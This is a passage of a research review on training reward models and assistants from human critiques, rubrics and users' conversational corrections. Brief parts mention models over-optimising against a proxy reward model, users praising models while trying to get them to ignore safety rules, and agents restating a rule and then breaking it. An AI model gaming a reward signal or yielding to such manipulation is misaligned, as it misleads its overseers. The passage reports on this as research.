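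A second way to use critiques is to turn them into a rubric, a list of criteria for judging answers. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did this with the HelpSteer3 critiques. A language model extracted the principles behind each critique and marked whether the answer satisfied them, quoting the words that supported each one. The landlord comment might become "friendly tone: no" and "covers the deposit: no". A reward model then learned to judge whether an answer satisfies a given principle. Reward models trained this way could outperform standard ones trained on comparisons of the same answers. Users can also name the principle they want answers judged on.

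The conversion loses a lot of detail. The researchers dropped principles that an answer only partly fulfilled (about 14%), because annotators may mean different things by words such as "slightly". They also kept a principle only if all the other annotators of the same answer had mentioned something similar. About 100,000 of the 1.2 million extracted principles remained, most commonly about clarity, accuracy and relevance. This filter removes careless comments, but it also removes anything that only one person cared about. A housing site that filtered critiques this way would keep the common preference for affordable flats but discard one student's request for an unfurnished flat.

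A third way is to train the reward model to write its own critique before giving a verdict. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, explain that training on verdicts alone often rewards a correct choice made for a bad reason, because a model choosing the better of two answers will be right half the time by guessing. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model of 2025, wrote critiques that missed the human critics' main points in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly. The researchers therefore gave their reward model one point for a correct choice and, only when the choice was correct, a bonus if its critique matched the main arguments of the human one.

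### Ye and Benton's experiments

Ye and Benton tested the second and third methods on tasks that have no answer key, using a stronger language model in place of the human expert throughout. Their results therefore measure how much information a critique gives a reward model, but not how long a person would take to write the critique or whether that person would still agree with it a week later.

In the first task, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, learned to write 1,000-word short stories. Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert, writing a detailed critique of a story and then scoring it from 0 to 100. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan the best first experiment for a proposed project in alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. The story task used 500 topics for training and 150 for testing, and the planning task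 used about 300 proposals for training and 60 for testing.

The expert graded only some of the outputs. A proxy reward model, built from the same model as the one in training, learned from these gradings and supplied the scores for reinforcement learning. The procedure was a loop:

1. The expert critiques and scores a sample of the model's current outputs.
2. The proxy learns from these gradings, either through its prompt or by fine-tuning, which means further training on examples.
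3. The model trains on the proxy's scores.
4. Sooner or later, the model finds kinds of output that the proxy overrates. Its proxy scores keep rising while the expert's scores fall, which is known as over-optimisation. Ye and Benton stop training when they detect this, or at fixed intervals, and start again with fresh critiques.

To find out how much the models could improve, Ye and Benton first trained them directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 gradings. The expert's average score rose by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the research plans. The performance gap recovered is the share of this gain that a cheaper method achieves:

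performance gap recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (highest score − starting score)

All three scores come from the expert. For the stories, recovering 80% of the gap means gaining about 31 points. Training on scores alone produced the highest score, so critiques aren't necessary to reach it. The experiments test how many gradings critiques save.

| Method | Stories | Research plans |
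|---|---|---|
| Proxy with an ordinary grading prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy with rubrics written from critiques | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer gradings | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on critiques and scores, smaller budgets | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on critiques and scores, largest budget | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

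For each rubric, the expert model studied ten graded outputs and wrote instructions for the proxy. Ye and Benton generated many candidate prompts and combined the three that agreed best with the expert. Most of the roughly 3,000 story gradings were used to choose between prompts and check for over-optimisation, so the rubrics themselves needed very few critiques. But rewriting the rubrics after the first round of training brought little further gain, and for the research plans they did no better than the ordinary prompt. Showing the proxy complete examples of the expert's gradings mostly failed too, except that using separate examples for each story topic recovered about 35% of the gap with around 5,000 gradings.

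Ye and Benton also tried having the expert critique the outputs on which the proxy's repeated scores varied most, or those on which the proxy disagreed most with the expert, but neither worked better than a random selection. In FlatFinder, by contrast, the choice of flats affected how many preferences people stated. The difference may be because the expert model had instructions to discuss everything notable about each output, so it didn't need a well-chosen example to prompt it to mention a criterion.

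Fine-tuning worked much better than prompting but needed more gradings at the start. On the stories, the smallest budget was 3,000 gradings at the start and 1,500 in each later round, and the largest was 20,000 and 10,000. Training the proxy on too few gradings made it agree with the expert less than it had before training.

Ye and Benton also looked for a way to judge a proxy without a full training run. For each topic, they measured how far each story's score was above or below the average, for both the proxy and the expert, and correlated the two sets of deviations. In theory, a small step of training on the proxy should raise the expert's scores whenever the average product of these deviations is positive. In practice, the expert's scores sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive. They think sudden failures, such as incoherent or overlong stories, may explain this.

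### Critiques compared with scores alone

To test whether the critiques mattered, Ye and Benton trained another proxy on the expert's scores without the text. They ran this test only on the stories, with as much data as the largest budget. In every round, the model over-optimised against this proxy within 200 steps, whereas it could train for 800 steps at a time against the proxy trained on critiques. Fresh scores made the scores-only proxy agree with the expert again, but the agreement soon collapsed.

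The reverse test used critiques without scores. The proxy was given the expert's critique of a story while grading it, then learned to produce similar gradings without the critique. This closed about 80% of the gap, as much as training on both critiques and scores with the same amount of data. For this expert, the critiques apparently contained nearly all the useful information in the scores.

The comparison with scores alone does not isolate the effect of the critiques, because the two proxies also differ in how they produce a score. The proxy trained on critiques writes an assessment first, while the scores-only proxy gives a number directly. Writing an assessment may make a grader more robust even without expert critiques. A better control would be a proxy that writes its own assessments but learns only from the expert's scores. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, although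 they found that the differences between methods were larger than those between runs.

Counting gradings treats a long critique and a single number as equal work, which is reasonable for a language model but not for a person. If a person takes four minutes to read a story, one to score it and ten to write a critique, then a score takes five minutes in total and a critique with a score takes 15. Needing 20 times fewer gradings would cut the hours by a factor of less than seven, and needing three times fewer would save no time. These times are invented, but with any realistic times the saving in hours would be smaller than the saving in gradings.

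The expert model was also unusually easy to learn from. It was prompted to dislike clichés and explicit philosophical musings, and to work out its score from its critique. Human critics may decide first and find reasons afterwards, and those reasons may explain the decision poorly. When the model graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. That figure measures only random variation, whereas a human critic's standards can also shift over weeks of reading stories.

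### Experiments with human critics

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba used human critiques from HelpSteer3 to run the control missing from the story experiment. Both of their reward models wrote critiques, but only one received a bonus for matching the human critiques. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the smaller version of the model picked the better answer 63.4% of the time with the bonus and 61.6% without it. (The paper prints the first average as 64.8%, but its seven results average 63.4%.) *EnGRICH* repeated the comparison with two other base models and found almost no benefit. One scored 66.3% with the bonus and 65.9% without it, and the other scored 67.2% with it and 67.4% without it.

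EnGRICH's own method did better, reaching 69.2% and 70.3%. It turns human critiques into a list of key points for each pair of answers and checks which of them the reward model's critique covers, misses or gets wrong, details that a single similarity score discards. The researchers also varied the number of human critiques from none to 12,000 while keeping the same 60,000 preference labels, and performance improved as they added critiques. This is good evidence that human critiques contain information that the labels lack. However, a stronger language model converted the critiques into key points and may have added information that wasn't in them. The experiment also doesn't show whether collecting more labels would have been a better use of the time spent writing critiques.

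Imitating human critiques directly was less reliable. Fine-tuning on the 12,000 critiques lowered one base model's average from 62.9% to 61.4% and raised the other's from 63.1% to 65.2%.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato et al., 2025) comes closest to comparing critiques with pairwise choices at equal annotation time. Annotators read a difficult question, a source document and two long answers. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, gave reasons, and said which answer was better. This took an average of 455 seconds per pair, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for choosing the better answer alone. Annotators evidently spent most of their time reading and comparing the answers, which they also have to do when they only choose. Writing reasons would probably add a larger share if the answers were short.

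The language model that had written the answers then revised them, fixing one disliked passage at a time. CH-Wang and colleagues trained copies of it on different kinds of pairs and had people compare the results on 40 new questions. The ratings below use the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rank players:

| Pairs used for training | Number of pairs | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0 | 1383 |
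| Two answers, ranked by a person | 277 | 1465 |
| An answer before and after fixing the first complaint | 277 | 1525 |
| An answer before and after fixing all complaints | 277 | 1612 |
| Every step of every revision | 1,303 | 1634 |

A lead of 169 points means that the model trained on every revision step should win about 73% of comparisons with the one trained on ranked answers, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 81%. Giving the ranking method 9% more pairs to make up for the difference in time would be unlikely to close the measured gap.

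The gain may not come from what people wrote, though, because the experiment had no group in which the model revised its answers without human complaints. A model told simply to improve its answer might make some of the same changes. CH-Wang and colleagues say they haven't yet tried replacing the human feedback with a model's own, a comparison that would show how much the highlighting contributed. The annotators also gave most of their reasons by ticking boxes such as "It's too wordy", with free text as an option, so the study tests critiques chosen from a menu more than critiques people write themselves.

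Explanations can also go in the reward model's prompt instead of being used to train it. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), 599 people judged messages and other actions by AI agents that might reveal private information. In one method, a language model judged new actions with people's labels and explanations for the same scenario in its prompt. In the other, a reward model was trained on labels from all the scenarios. All three small models trained in the study did better with the first method. For the best model, 32.6% of actions neither leaked sensitive information nor left out relevant information, compared with 26.1% under the second method. But the first method also used labels for missing information, which the second did not, so the explanations may not have caused the improvement.

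People can also correct a program's guesses about their reasons. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, asked 450 people to make 20 choices about moral dilemmas and 449 others to make 20 choices between films. After each choice, one group could keep or remove three inferences about what mattered to them, such as emotional depth, and another could change each inference on a five-level scale. A third group only made choices.

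For the dilemmas, adding these corrections improved predictions of the same people's other choices by 4.5 percentage points with the keep-or-remove version and 2.3 with the scale. For films, the scale improved predictions by 2.6 points and the keep-or-remove version didn't improve them. People still preferred the film profile that included their keep-or-remove corrections to the one without them, so their approval was a poor guide to whether the corrections had made it more accurate. The corrections helped most when the program had only a few choices to work from. The comparison held the number of choices fixed but not the time people spent, so it can't show whether a few extra choices would have been just as useful.

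### How evaluators differ from shoppers

The recommender experiments and these training methods both rely on reactions to something a person has seen, but the person's situation is different:

| | Shopper | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Whose needs matter | Her own | Usually someone else's |
| What the system can offer | Items in a catalogue | Any text the model can write |
| What happens after a critique | She sees another option and can react again | Someone else, or a model, uses the critique |
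| How an experimenter can check the result | She reviews the whole catalogue | Nobody can review every possible answer |

Evaluators in these studies critiqued answers to questions they had not asked themselves. The HelpSteer3 questions came from other people's conversations with chatbots, and CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators to imagine having posed a question that a language model had invented. If an evaluator calls an answer too long, the person who asked may agree, or the evaluator may be tired of long answers after reading them all afternoon. A student who calls a flat too far away, by contrast, knows how far she is willing to walk. Having evaluators who judge on someone else's behalf matters less for privacy, because Tamber and colleagues wanted to learn what people in general consider appropriate to share.

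Some critiques are easier to satisfy but less informative when the output is open-ended. No flat in the student's catalogue was both the cheapest and the closest, so she had to decide how much more rent she would pay for a shorter walk. A language model, however, can make the landlord message friendlier and also add a question about the deposit. The developer then learns that the evaluator wanted both changes, but not which mattered more. To learn that, the developer would need to offer versions that improve one thing but worsen the other.

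Answers also vary in ways that are hard to list. Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model find the main dimensions on which options in a domain differ, then measured how much of the variation in a numerical representation of the options those dimensions covered. Fifteen dimensions covered 17% of the variation for wines but only 6% for language model answers. A list of attributes would therefore leave out more of the differences between answers than between wines, though some of what it leaves out may not matter to anyone.

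Researchers can't measure decision accuracy without a complete catalogue of possible answers. Instead, they test whether a reward model predicts other people's choices, or whether judges prefer the trained model's answers. These tests can show that a method works on average, but not that it interpreted a particular critique correctly. A more direct check would be to show evaluators the original and revised answers in random order a few days later and ask which they prefer. This could reveal a misread critique or a change of mind, but not whether a much better answer was possible.

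In a critiquing-based recommender, some of this checking happens automatically, because the shopper can object when the next flat isn't what she meant. In the HelpSteer3 procedure, the critique goes to an editor, and the critic can't respond to the edit. Ye and Benton's expert sees new outputs in each round, but it grades them afresh without indicating whether they address its earlier criticisms.

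### Recommender findings that may carry over

Showing several options at once probably explained example critiquing's early advantage over dynamic critiquing, and it may also help evaluators of language models give better critiques. An evaluator who sees one message to a landlord may not think of the deposit until a second message mentions it. Tamber and colleagues similarly noticed that annotators judged what an action left out largely by looking at what the other one included. The HelpSteer3 critics could also look at both answers before finishing their comments, which the researchers say kept them from being too harsh about minor faults. But neither study varied the number of answers, so the benefit of showing several is untested on language models. Researchers could test it by asking people to critique the same answer alone or beside three others, then checking which critiques led to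 revisions that the critics preferred.

Suggesting critiques to evaluators has only been partly tested. The corrections in the film and dilemma experiments show that people can usefully respond to proposed reasons, but those participants weren't judging language model answers. CH-Wang and colleagues used a menu of reasons for such answers but didn't compare it with free text. In shopping, people gave more weight to attributes that a recommendation program included, and instructions to evaluators could have the same effect. Wang and colleagues encouraged HelpSteer3 critics to say whether code had enough explanatory comments. The edited coding answers were on average 782 characters longer than the originals, which the researchers attributed partly to editors adding comments and explanations. There was no comparison group without this instruction, so we can't tell how many critics would have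 raised the point themselves.

To guard against this kind of influence, Tamber and colleagues had annotators submit their own judgement and explanation before seeing an AI-written comparison of the two actions. Annotators could then revise their answers. A developer could likewise ask for a free-form critique first and offer a menu of suggestions afterwards. Keeping both versions would show what the menu added, although a person might still accept a suggestion just because it sounded reasonable.

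These studies of human critics did not test asking the same person the same question more than once. The kidney experiments suggest that a single critique of a close case may be a poor record of someone's view. Developers more often ask several people once each. HelpSteer3 collected three to five critiques of an answer and kept the three whose overall ratings agreed best, because early checks suggested that outliers were usually mistaken. This is a sensible way to remove errors, but it can't distinguish a careless evaluator from one with unusual and settled preferences. Asking the outlier again would help distinguish them.

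The second question would be a fairer test if, instead of simply asking for another critique, it showed evaluators their own earlier complaints, mixed with other people's and without names, and asked which ones they agree with. When four annotators marked the same 100 items, they agreed moderately on which answer was better but hardly at all on the exact passages and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that people who didn't mention a fault might still have agreed that it was one. The same could happen when one person critiques the same items on two different days.

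## Learning from corrections that users volunteer in conversation

People often correct a chatbot without being asked. Suppose a student asks for a message to a landlord, reads the draft and types "shorter, and ask about the deposit". This is close to example critiquing, because she writes the critique herself, about an output she needs, and the next draft shows her whether the system understood. Unlike a paid evaluator, who has to comment on every answer, the student comments only when it seems worth the trouble, much as people searching for housing volunteered preferences when they expected this to improve their results. Developers therefore get critiques from people who need the output, but learn little about the users who said nothing.

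### How often users give feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, examined 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models. After they removed offensive and non-English chats, 223 remained, and 77 of these (35%) contained feedback on the model's previous answer. They sorted the 101 cases into five kinds:

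| What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and how to fix it | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Points out an error only | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Approves | "Thank you" | 9 |

Only the 18 cases in the third row are clearly critiques, since those users said what should be different. A rephrased request implies a critique, but someone has to compare it with the original request to identify the critique.

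Feedback seems to be more common in longer chats about real tasks. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. In the 34 conversations from WildChat, a collection closer to everyday use, feedback appeared in 30 of the 34 second user messages and 85 of the 86 from the fifth onwards. They define feedback broadly, including requests such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" That user may have wanted labels from the start or thought of them only after seeing the plot.

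Programs are much worse than people at spotting feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues prompted a language model with definitions of the five kinds of feedback. In the hand-labelled chats, it marked 134 passages as feedback. Only 58 of these were correct, and it missed 43 of the 101 real cases. They then ran it on the whole collection and got 173,859 examples. If the same share of these were wrong, about 99,000 would not count as feedback under the hand labelling, though the researchers consider many of the false alarms debatable.

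They also fine-tuned three models on answers users had approved. An annotator preferred the fine-tuned versions to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the originals had no training in conversation, so training on almost any competent chat answers might have improved them.

### Training on praise and complaints

Praise can reward the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praised answers were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen requests. When they read a sample, they saw users thanking models for meeting requests that the models should have refused. In some LMSYS chats, the praise was part of an attempt to get the model to ignore its safety rules.

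They therefore concentrated on complaints. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, either with or without seeing the complaint. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 20,000 such answers at a time and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short exercises, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. These are the results with WildChat data:

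| Answers used for training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written to address the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

The training set that used the content of the complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench but the worst of the three sets on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess unstated wishes follows explicit instructions less closely.

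Many complaints apply only to the person who made them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. If a developer trains a model to answer the original request with a vegan recipe, everyone who asks for a pasta recipe gets a vegan one. The researchers had a language model judge which pieces of feedback should apply to everyone asking the same question, and it accepted only 47.9%. A human reviewer checked a sample of these judgments and agreed with 86% of them.

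With the remaining feedback, they tested whether a complaint helps a model revise its answer. A large model's revisions resolved the user's complaint in 89% of real cases with the feedback and 70% without it. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. The improvement is unsurprising, since the feedback told the models what to fix, and the automatic check of whether a real complaint was resolved agreed only weakly with human annotators.

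Their more useful finding is that a strong language model judging such revisions without seeing the feedback often doesn't prefer the one that fixed the problem. They had this judge compare revisions made with and without feedback, in cases where only the one made with feedback had worked. For the real complaints, the judge preferred the fixed answer in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. When it didn't, it may sometimes have been right, since a revision can fix one fault and get worse in other ways.

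A second experiment used errors the researchers had planted, such as a database command that would delete every user instead of only the inactive ones. The right answer was known, but the judge still chose it in only 55% of the large model's cases, compared with 81% of the small model's. MT-Bench and WildBench scores also come from a language model judge, so the table above may not show the full value of complaints.

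### Comparing predictions with and without the follow-up

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to train on follow-ups without sorting them or writing new answers. It relies on the fact that a model can often tell what it should have done once it has seen the user's reaction. The method works like this:

1. The program takes a conversation *x*, the model's answer *y* and the user's next message *o*.
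2. For each token of the answer (a word or part of a word), it computes how likely the model was to produce that token at that point.
3. It adds the user's next message to the prompt, with an instruction to use it as a guide, and computes the probabilities of the same tokens again.
4. It gives each token *yᵢ* a score, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

*Aᵢ* = log [ π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *o*, earlier tokens) / π(*yᵢ* | *x*, earlier tokens) ]

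5. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely when the follow-up is absent.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they had said YES or NO only. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seeing this objection raises the model's probability of "YES" from 0.7 to 0.8 and lowers its probability of the comma that follows from 0.6 to 0.05. The scores, which are the logs of the ratios of new to old probability, are 0.13 and −2.48. Training then barely affects the first word but makes the model much less likely to continue after it. A pairwise comparison of two whole answers wouldn't show which part of the answer was at fault.

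The instruction in step 3 matters because the method works only if the model treats the user's message as guidance on what the answer should have been. If the model treated an objection to wordiness purely as evidence about what had happened, a wordy answer would become more likely, because users don't object to wordiness in concise answers.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under idealised assumptions, the score of a whole answer equals the user's hidden reward for it minus a normalising term. Training would then lead the model to give answers the user values more. The assumptions concern both how users respond and how the model uses their messages, so the result doesn't cover users who are mistaken or keep quiet.

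Researchers trained four small models on about 50,000 interactions from 14,000 WildChat conversations, which other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answer quality, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on difficult maths and coding questions. When the models were trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B's gains shrank to 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and 0.6 on IFEval.

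Ordinary fine-tuning on the logged answers, many of them written by older models, cut Qwen3-4B's win rate from 37.9% to 18.9%, so the improvement did not come from imitating those answers.

Many follow-ups have nothing to do with the previous answer. In one example, a user who had received a draft email next asked "What is 27*4?", and the scores were close to zero throughout, so the model would have learned almost nothing. This is useful, but the evidence is selected examples rather than a count over real logs. Kleine Buening and colleagues also saw weakly positive scores after some changes of topic. In those cases the method treats moving on as weak approval, although the user may have given up on the earlier request. Some recommenders similarly treat silence about an attribute as a wish to keep it.

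The same method can adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions. The researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, and the model soon adapted to the new ones. But a simulated user with a fixed profile is a favourable case. If a real user asks for more detail one day because the topic is unfamiliar, a model that adapts this quickly might treat the request as a change of taste.

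### Separating corrections from refinements

A single message can contain several kinds of feedback. Suppose the student asked for a message of under 100 words and got 150. She replies: "That's over 100 words. Make it friendlier, and find me a van for moving day." Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, have the model split such a message into parts and compare each part with the original task. Let *V*(*x*) be all the answers that fully satisfy task *x*, and *V*(*x*; *c*) those that also satisfy the comment *c*. The comment is then one of three types:

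- **Fix**, if *V*(*x*; *c*) = *V*(*x*). Every valid answer had to meet it already, as with the word limit.
- **Spec**, if *V*(*x*; *c*) is smaller than *V*(*x*) but not empty. Some valid answers meet it and others don't, as with friendliness.
- **Null**, if it gives no reliable direction for this task, as with the van.

In 15,000 examples of real feedback, the extracted comments were 19% Fix, 43% Spec and 38% Null. Most of what users said therefore gave no reason to change the model's default behaviour.

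Li and colleagues trained two small add-ons to the same model. The first learned the fixes using a version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, with a penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour. The second received only the task and the first one's answer, and learned either to keep the answer or to describe the refinement still missing.

On MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated feedback, this raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9. The earlier method, trained on whole follow-ups, reached 49.6. Gains from real feedback were smaller. For a second model, Ministral3-14B, they were 3.8 points on IFEval, 2.5 on AlpacaEval and 1.1 on held-out requests from real users. One likely reason is that the real feedback was lower in quality. A language model rated the first feedback on a task as fully usable in 97.0% of simulated tasks but only 50.4% of real ones.

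Further tests support keeping refinements separate. When Li and colleagues trained refinements into Ministral's default behaviour along with the fixes, its MemoryBench score fell from 53.2 to 51.1, about the same as when they discarded the refinements (51.4). The second add-on also needed training examples of answers to leave alone. Without them, the IFEval score fell from 69.7% to 57.6%, probably because the model kept refining answers that already followed the instructions.

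The second add-on doesn't identify the user, so it can learn that people often want friendlier messages to landlords, but not that this student wants them and her flatmate doesn't.

### When users thank the model for a failure

Small errors in reading feedback can build up if a model keeps training on its own work. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) followed this process over 127 runs lasting from two weeks to a year. In most of them, a very small model (Qwen3 0.6B) attempted 30 tasks a day in WebShop, a simulated online store. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as good. Kongsilp varied the judge and tested the model on 50 other tasks, scored from 0 to 100:

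| Who chose the attempts to learn from | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| Nobody (no training) | 14 |
| The model itself | 27 |
| The model itself, after reading the user's reaction | 23 |
| The true outcome | 63 |

The model that judged its own work without seeing the user's reaction averaged 55 on day 7, then declined. The version that also read the reaction ended at 5 after Kongsilp ran it for a year.

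Kongsilp then trained a separate program to judge attempts from the user's reaction alone. Its second version judged the reactions of simulated users who were sometimes polite when the model failed. In three of five runs, the score fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night. The program had accepted one to three attempts in which the model bought nothing and the user thanked it for trying.

A third version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. This kept four of five runs between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the runs trained on true outcomes. By day 60 these four had dropped to between 9 and 22, although at least 90% of the attempts they learned from had succeeded. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, but Kongsilp doesn't know whether that caused the decline.

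In a customer service simulation, the customers couldn't see whether the agent had made the right change in the company's database. They often thanked it sincerely for work it had got wrong, and only 20% of the conversations accepted for training had succeeded. A somewhat larger model's completion rate on the test tasks fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. The rate also fell, though only to 13%, when the model trained on the true outcomes, so misleading thanks can explain only part of the drop.

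These models were tiny, the users were simulated, and the shopping model learned little beyond how to complete a purchase. A large model trained on many thousands of chats would be very unlikely to collapse after one bad example. But no model can learn from a user's reaction what the user didn't know. A student can see that a flat is too expensive, but may not notice that a chatbot has misread her tenancy agreement.

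### How much "too long" covers

Suppose the student's only comment on the landlord message is "too long". She may mean this draft, all messages to landlords, or everything the assistant writes. Say the chances are 60%, 30% and 10%. Assume also that she objects to a long answer 90% of the time if her preference covers it, and 20% of the time otherwise. If she says "too long" about a second landlord message, the three readings get weights of 0.6 × 0.2, 0.3 × 0.9 and 0.1 × 0.9. Dividing each by their total of 0.48 gives the second row below, and a further complaint about a recipe gives the third:

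| Latest complaint | This answer only | Messages to landlords | Every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Second message | 25% | 56% | 19% |
| Recipe | 15% | 34% | 51% |

The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a system needs complaints about different tasks to tell a narrow preference from a general one. If the system shortens every response after the user's first complaint, it never observes how she would have reacted to a long recipe.

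Systems that store preferences can easily make this mistake. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark of how stored memories affect a model's answers, counts it as an error when a system records a lasting preference for ANSI C, a version of the C programming language, after a user asks once for code in it.

Models can overgeneralise even when the user states the scope. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, use the example "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". They found that a model with such a comment in its prompt also applied it where it didn't belong. Their remedy is to train the model on three sets of requests. For the comment "for Python coding questions, give only the code", these would be:

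- **In scope:** "Write a basic Queue class in Python."
- **Near scope:** "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?"
- **Out of scope:** "When did the Haitian revolution begin?"

GPT-4 writes the first two sets, and the third comes from an existing collection. The model answers every request and then revises only the in-scope answers to fit the comment. Training minimises:

loss = *L*(prefer the revised answers in scope) + *λ*₁ × *L*(keep the answers out of scope) + *λ*₂ × *L*(keep the answers near scope)

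The two *λ* values set how strongly the model has to preserve its old behaviour. The trained model followed the comments about as well as a model that had them in its prompt, with 30% less overgeneralisation. But GPT-4 has to decide which prompts each comment applies to. That is manageable when the comment mentions Python, but a comment like "too long" contains no information about where it applies.

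### Remembering a correction without following it

An assistant can also store corrections and add them to later prompts, which steers the model without retraining it. But the model's output may not reflect a stored preference, whereas a recommender uses its stored weights every time it calculates a recommendation.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, measured how often this happens. They collected real corrections from long sessions with coding agents, such as reminders to delete temporary files, and built 19 new tasks to which the same preferences applied. Averaged over six models, the agents followed these shares of the preferences:

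| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| The task only | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| All stored rules, in plain language | 55.0% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with stated conditions, plus a check of the result | 70.1% |

Picking out the relevant rules made no difference by itself. Agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it, which may be why checking the result helped.

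Zhou and colleagues' own system, TellOnce, turns corrections into rules with conditions and exceptions. It doesn't store instructions meant for a single task, and it leaves a rule inactive if the rule's meaning or scope is unclear. It removes an existing requirement only when the user explicitly withdraws it, and the user's current instructions always take priority. In one test on new tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol violated 39% of the applicable preferences with TellOnce and 82% with the best competing memory system. Each simulated user had a written profile that specified when each preference applied, so every correction had a correct scope, but a real user may not have decided yet when a preference should apply.

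Recording the scope correctly doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a memory system that has a separate field for scope and also marks preferences the user has withdrawn. The system recorded the withdrawal in all ten test cases, but one agent that used these records answered only one of the ten related questions correctly, and the other answered only two.

One possible remedy is to have the model decide, as a separate step, whether to use a stored preference. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) includes a prompt that has the model mark each preference "apply" or "suppress" before it answers. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) adds a middle option, in which the preference supports the task without dominating it.

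### Preferences that people can read and edit

If a system describes its record of someone's preferences in words, that person can find mistakes in it. In experiments with films and moral dilemmas, Wojtowicz and colleagues described each person's tastes on ten named scales. One film scale ran from "emotionally neutral" (for example, *Meet the Spartans*) to "highly emotional" (*The Color Purple*).

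A model limited to a few readable scales predicted people's choices better than one limited to ten random directions in the data, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. It did at least as well as a model using the ten directions that captured the most variation.

People's edits to the program's guesses entered the model through the last term of this formula:

loss = misfit to the person's choices + (*λ*/2)‖*θ*‖² + (*μ*/2)‖*θ* − *θ̄*‖²

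*θ* is the list of weights on the ten scales, *θ̄* is the list that the edits imply, and *μ* sets how strongly the program pulls *θ* towards *θ̄*. The program therefore balances what people say about themselves against what they choose. During the dilemma sessions *μ* was 2, but later analysis showed that settings between 0.01 and 1 predicted choices better, so the edits contained useful information but the program had relied on them too heavily.

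Each participant in the editing groups had to check 60 guesses. Paid volunteers will do this work, but ordinary users may not. In the user study for *Semantic Commit* (2025), a tool for revising an AI system's stored instructions and memories, only four of the eight participants who had used assistants with lasting memories actively managed what was stored.

An assistant could instead ask a question when it is unsure, such as "Shorter messages to your landlord, or shorter answers in general?" If answering takes the student five seconds and undoing a wrong guess takes her 20, asking saves time on average whenever the guess would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. In the "too long" example, the most likely reading is wrong at least 40% of the time at every stage, so asking would save her time. But she may not have thought about answers in general until the assistant asked, so her reply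 could express a preference she formed on the spot.

Social media companies have begun to offer similar controls for feeds. Instagram users can view what the app predicts they want to see in its short videos and tell it what to change, according to Android Central's *'Dear Algo,' Threads made it easy for me to control my feed's algorithm*. Princeton University's *What happens when social media users take back control?* describes Bonsai, a research tool that starts with a person's plain-English description of their ideal feed. A language model then suggests matching accounts, hashtags and feeds, which the person can edit.

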